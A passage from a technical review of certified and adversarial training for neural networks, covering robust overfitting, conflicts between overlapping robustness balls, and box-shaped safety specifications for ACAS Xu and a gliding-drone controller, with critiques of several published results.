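Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by about nine points since IBP, but at 8/255 the best ReLU network in the table is only 0.56 points ahead of IBP. That lead is close to the 0.50-point margin of error in De Palma's figures for CC-Dist, which cover six training runs. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with 300 trials per benchmark and compared them over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods produced some of the best trade-offs, and IBP and CROWN-IBP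 were the strongest where clean accuracy was high.

Comparisons between the newest methods also depend on who runs them. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and got 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.65 points above De Palma's own CC-Dist result, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

Published figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When Kaulen's team instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, every method had worse trade-offs on the test set.

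### Properties other than robustness

Most certified training is about classification robustness. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues listed extending it to general logical properties as future work, because training on a logical loss alone gives almost no formal guarantee.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes an earlier example, ART, which adds a "correctness loss" to training for safety properties written as linear constraints. If this loss reaches zero, the network is certain to be safe, though training may not get that far. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, 36 of 45 networks violated their safety properties after standard training. ART made all 45 safe but lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points, even for the networks that were already safe. *SMiLE*, which replaces part of the network with limits on its hidden values, also trains against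 a set of outputs larger than the network can produce.

Standard robustness should be easy to add, because the output at the original example is a fixed number. If an output is 0.5 at $x$ and IBP bounds it between 0.2 and 0.9 in the ball, it can change by at most 0.4. CC-Dist already trains on a closely related bound on how far the network's hidden values can move from the teacher's fixed values.

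Lipschitz robustness is harder because it requires the change in output to be at most $L\lVert z - x \rVert$, which is zero at $z = x$. If IBP bounds the two sides separately, it compares the largest possible change in output with the smallest possible limit, so the bound on the violation stays positive unless the bound on the change is also zero. Splitting the ball doesn't solve the problem, because at least one piece always contains $x$.

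## What a ball around each training example covers and leaves out

Certified training can prove that a property holds throughout the ball around a training example, but the value of the proof depends on the ball's size. If the balls are too large, any network may be unable to satisfy the property in all of them. Balls small enough to avoid this problem leave out nearly all the inputs that the network will receive in use.

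### When two balls make contradictory demands

If two examples with different labels are at most 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no network can satisfy classification robustness around both.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close differently labelled images come to each other in four collections. The last column of the table is half the smallest distance, which is the radius at which the first conflict appears:

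| Images | Usual ε | Closest training pair with different labels | First conflict at ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

At the usual radii, only a handful of faulty images conflict. In SVHN, one image appeared with more than one label, which is a conflict even at ε = 0. The figure for SVHN leaves out three of the dataset's 73,257 images.

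In 2019, Fischer and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, almost three times the limit of 0.106. At least two of their training constraints therefore contradicted each other, which is another reason to doubt the reported 99.95% security.

Overlapping balls conflict only if the property cannot hold for both training examples at a point the balls share. The 2024 experiment that required the true class's logit to be at least 3 on MNIST used ε = 0.4, which is also above the limit. That requirement was still possible to meet because two logits can both be at least 3 at the same point.

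When the demands conflict, a classifier can do no better than guess. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three equally common classes whose balls all meet at one point. An attacker can move every example to that point, so even the best classifier, which picks a class at random there, is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class moves just far enough away that its ball no longer touches the others, only the other two classes conflict, and the unavoidable error falls to one third. A tiny change in the data can therefore cause a large change in the lowest achievable error.

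Conflicts are more common in some other kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to zeros and ones. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples. Casadio and colleagues point out that some images are so ambiguous that a small change *should* change the prediction. Training for classification robustness around many such images could greatly reduce accuracy.

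The distance between classes gives an upper limit for ε but is a poor guide to the best value. In experiments on robustness to corrupted inputs, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the best training radius on CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the radius based on class separation. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the best radius was about twice the one based on class separation.

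### Inputs outside every ball

The worst-case objective depends only on the network's outputs inside the training balls. For example, the two-input classifier satisfies $m(z) \ge 0$ throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), but it would have a margin of −0.2 on a new positive example at (0.3, 0.5).

The balls cover very little of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a ball of radius 8/255 fills at most $(16/255)^{3072}$ of that space, and all 50,000 training balls together fill less than $10^{-3600}$ of it. Most possible images look like static, which no one needs the network to classify. But the balls also leave out almost every new photograph, because it would have to match a training image to within 8/255 in every pixel.

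A classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest training example is robust within ε of the training examples if those of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for new examples. If every image that could belong to one class is at least $2r$ from every image that could belong to another, then predicting the class with the nearest such image is accurate, and remains so under any change of up to $r$. A training procedure has only a sample of these images, and the proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier from it.

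### Robust overfitting

Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarially trained networks can withstand attacks in the balls around training examples but often fail in the balls around new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that further adversarial training can make a network less robust around new examples, whereas continuing ordinary training usually does no harm. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error under a 10-step PGD attack. The error kept falling on training images, but on test images it reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end.

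The same thing happened on other collections. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network got wrong under attack:

| Images | ε | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Overlap between balls with different labels can't be the cause on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that every test image was at least 0.220 from the nearest training image of another class. That is over three times 16/255 (about 0.063), the distance between centres at which balls of radius 8/255 touch.

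The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, kept the network that did best on them, and got a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best network at any point in that run. Early stopping also cast doubt on earlier progress, because plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, a well-known refinement of adversarial training. Wider networks had lower errors but still overfitted. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, reduced the error to 40.2%. No other addition clearly improved on early stopping alone.

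### Training examples that a network can only memorise

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces much of the problem to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network when it was most robust. When the design had 18 layers, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. With a much larger design the number was 1,559, so these images are too hard for a network of a given size to learn robustly, rather than simply mislabelled.

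Lee and Chung argue that a network first learns the features that hold up under attack. The examples it can classify with these features then contribute little to the gradient, which comes mostly from the hard examples. The network can reduce its loss on those only by memorising meaningless details of each image, which gives an attacker new details to exploit in other images. They prove this for a small two-layer network on artificial data. On CIFAR-10, replacing learnable images with hard ones made the overfitting worse, as the theory predicts.

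Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea by removing images. When the training set included the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, the network could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack. When those images were left out, it got 0% on them, so training on the other images had not helped. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy on test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the gain is small, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.5 points.

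Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) offer a different explanation in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels do to cars and trucks. They help to rule out the other eight classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Wei and colleagues found that networks relied increasingly on shared features until robustness peaked, then dropped them as training reduced the remaining loss. The two explanations are compatible, and Robey and colleagues' suspicion about using cross-entropy in the search could also be right.

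The remedies all use softer labels to relax the property that cross-entropy enforces. With ordinary labels, that property is that the true class has a probability of 1. No network ever satisfies it, so training keeps pushing the probability up in every ball. If a softer label gives 0.9 to the true class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.91, and a higher probability increases the loss. Lee and colleagues soften the labels more for harder images. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which soft labels from a teacher network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

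The choice of teacher affects the student's robustness. Lee and Chung used five training methods to compare a teacher that was confident on the hard images with one that was unsure about them. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the unsure one. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.68% and 50.59%, respectively. The two teachers differed in other ways, but across a wider collection of teachers, the less confident ones also had more robust students.

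A classifier can be correct throughout every training ball and still fail around new examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some very simple families of classifiers, choosing the classifier with the fewest failures in the training balls can leave a large error around unseen examples, however much data there is. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that bagging solves this problem. Bagging trains a classifier on each of many random samples of the training data and returns the majority prediction.

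Voting works because the classifiers tend to fail in different places. Suppose five classifiers each have one counterexample in the ball around a new input, each at a different point. Every classifier fails the robustness requirement, but at least four of the five are right at every point, so the majority vote has no counterexample in the ball.

The vote's error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the family is perfectly robust and that training finds the true minimum on each sample, which PGD training doesn't do. The vote may also need to be very large. Montasser proves that for some families with $d = 10$, every method needs at least 2,047 training runs.

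### Pixels, sensor readings and sentences

An l-infinity ball lets every coordinate change by up to the same amount. This suits pixels, which all measure brightness on one scale, but sensor readings come in different units. One of the drone controllers described below takes a vertical velocity between −0.61 and −0.04 metres per second and a horizontal position between 0.48 and 41.71 metres. A change of 0.3 is more than half of the first range but less than 1% of the second. Rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 makes the changes comparable. In the original units, the ball is then a box with a different width in each direction.

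Sentences raise a harder problem because a language model represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding, and only some points in the embedding space correspond to sentences. Flinkow and colleagues, citing Casadio's 2025 work on verifying language models, warn that the ball around one sentence may not contain any other valid sentence. A network could then satisfy a property throughout the ball without being robust to any rewording of the sentence.

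A box can fit the data more closely than a ball. Suppose two versions of a sentence have the embeddings (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8). The smallest box that contains both is 0.4 wide and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.04. The smallest l-infinity ball that contains both is a square with sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.16, and most of the extra area is unrelated to either sentence. With hundreds of coordinates, the difference in volume can be enormous.

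### From a ball to a box

In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues allow requirements of the form

$$\forall x. \; P(x) \rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

which reads: whenever the input meets condition $P$, the output meets condition $Q$. $P$ consists of statements such as $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, which set constant limits on one coordinate at a time. Together they define a box. A coordinate that $P$ doesn't mention gets its limits from the range of the data. A differentiable logic turns $Q$ into a violation loss, and the box replaces the ball in the worst-case objective. PGD needs only one change, which is to clip each coordinate to its own limits.

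Joining two conditions with "and" gives the overlap of two boxes, which is also a box. Flinkow and colleagues also allow "or" and "not" in $P$, but these usually produce regions of other shapes. An "or" can still be handled with boxes, because "if $P_1$ or $P_2$, then $Q$" is equivalent to requiring $Q$ in each of two boxes separately.

The box can surround a training example or be global, meaning that it doesn't depend on any example. If the box is global and $Q$ refers only to the output at $x$, every training example has the same worst violation, so the average of maxima becomes a single maximum. A network that satisfies a global property does so at every input in the box, including inputs unlike any in the training data, but the search has to cover a much larger region.

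### A collision-avoidance property

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a well-known set of global properties. Its networks score five pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the *lowest* score. The second property, φ2, requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option.

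The condition on the inputs gives this box:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 ft | from the data |
| Angle to the intruder | from the data | from the data |
| Intruder's heading | from the data | from the data |
| Own speed | 1,145 ft/s | from the data |
| Intruder's speed | from the data | 60 ft/s |

An l-infinity ball could hardly express this. Three inputs have a limit on one side only, and the other two can take any value.

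The condition on the output is that at least one other piece of advice scores higher than "clear of conflict":

$$(y_{COC} < y_{WL}) \vee (y_{COC} < y_{WR}) \vee (y_{COC} < y_{SL}) \vee (y_{COC} < y_{SR}),$$

where the other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Leaving ties aside, DL2 turns this into a product of four differences. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.5 and the others 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the violation is

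$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.0024.$$

Raising any one of the four above 0.5 reduces the violation to zero. The slope is steepest for weak right, which at 0.4 is the closest to 0.5. To find a counterexample, DL2 minimises the loss of the negated condition. This loss is the sum of the amounts by which the other scores exceed the score for "clear of conflict".

### A gliding drone

The training data for ACAS Xu aren't public, so Flinkow and colleagues tested their framework on a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. Its controller is a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The six inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle, how fast that angle changes, and the horizontal and vertical position. The output, between 0.181 and 0.193, sets the drone's centre of mass, which makes it pitch up or down. The drone should follow the line $y = -x$.

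They trained separate networks for four properties:

1. Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, so the drone pitches down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.190.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, so the drone pitches up.
4. Close to the line, the output meets a Lipschitz limit with $L = 0.3$.

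The table gives constraint security as a percentage and the root mean square prediction error in units of 0.0001. The error after ordinary training was 3.6 in these units.

| Property | Security, ordinary | Security, DL2 | Security, fuzzy | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81–85.94 | 10.4 | 10.8–11.2 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
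| 4 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 | 18.5 | 21.7 |

Security rose from 0–34% to 72–98%, but prediction error grew by a factor of 1.8 to 6. For the Lipschitz property, the error reached 15–18% of the controller's output range, which may be too much for a drone that has to follow a line. As with the MNIST experiment in the same paper, there was no formal proof.

All the security figures are multiples of 1/64, so the evaluation probably used 64 examples. DL2's lead on the third property would then be two examples. The fuzzy logic's lead on the fourth, 60 against 46, is larger, though it comes from a single training run.

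The Lipschitz results are hard to reconcile with the printed units. If outputs stay within a range of 0.012, any two inputs more than 0.04 apart automatically meet the limit of $L = 0.3$, and nearly all random points in these boxes are much further than that from the example. Yet the ordinary network met the limit at only 57.81% of random points. The networks probably worked with rescaled numbers, in which case $L = 0.3$ is not a limit in the printed units.

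### Conditions that tie coordinates together

"Far above the line" means $y \ge 2 - x$, so the minimum height depends on the horizontal position. A box can't express this because its limits are constants. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use a training example's horizontal position $x_0$ and require $y \ge 2 - x_0$.

This changes the property. For an example at $x_0 = 10$, the condition is $y \ge -8$. Unless the code also restricts the horizontal position, the box contains the point $x = 1$, $y = -8$, which is 7 metres below the line. In that case, training would teach the drone to pitch down where it should pitch up, which might account for some of the added prediction error.

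One solution is to use many narrow boxes. For $x$ between 10 and 11, the box with $y \ge -8$ lies entirely within the true region and misses only a thin triangle. About 42 such strips would cover the drone's whole range. Another solution is to project directly onto the region $x + y \ge 2$ instead of a box. The nearest point is easy to compute. If the sum is too small, the projection adds half of the shortfall to each coordinate, so (0.5, 0.5) moves to (1, 1). DL2 already allows any convex set with a fast projection, although combining this condition with limits on the other inputs takes more work. For sentences, the tightest convex region around a set of embeddings would be more accurate than a box, but constructing it takes a lot of computation.

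### One specification for training and proof

Casadio and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a network to satisfy a property, try to prove that it does, and retrain it if the proof fails. The cycle makes sense only if training and verification use the same property. The Vehicle language is designed to ensure this. The user writes a specification once, and the software translates it into both a loss for training and a query for a verifier.

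So far, published experiments rely mainly on the second translation. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues wrote that Vehicle's training algorithm wasn't final, so they couldn't compare it with their own. In their May 2026 experiments with QLL, they used Vehicle to pass properties to Marabou but trained the networks in a separate Python framework, based on the same formulas.

It is hard to keep two versions of a formula consistent. The 2025 paper states the limit on the intruder's speed in φ2 correctly as an inequality, but lists 60 ft/s as a lower limit in the box, which would describe *faster* intruders. Its definition of "moving fast" for the drone requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3, although the velocity in the data is never below 0.97. Taken literally, that box is empty, so every network satisfies the third property. The ordinary network scored 0%, so the code must have used a different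 condition from the printed one.
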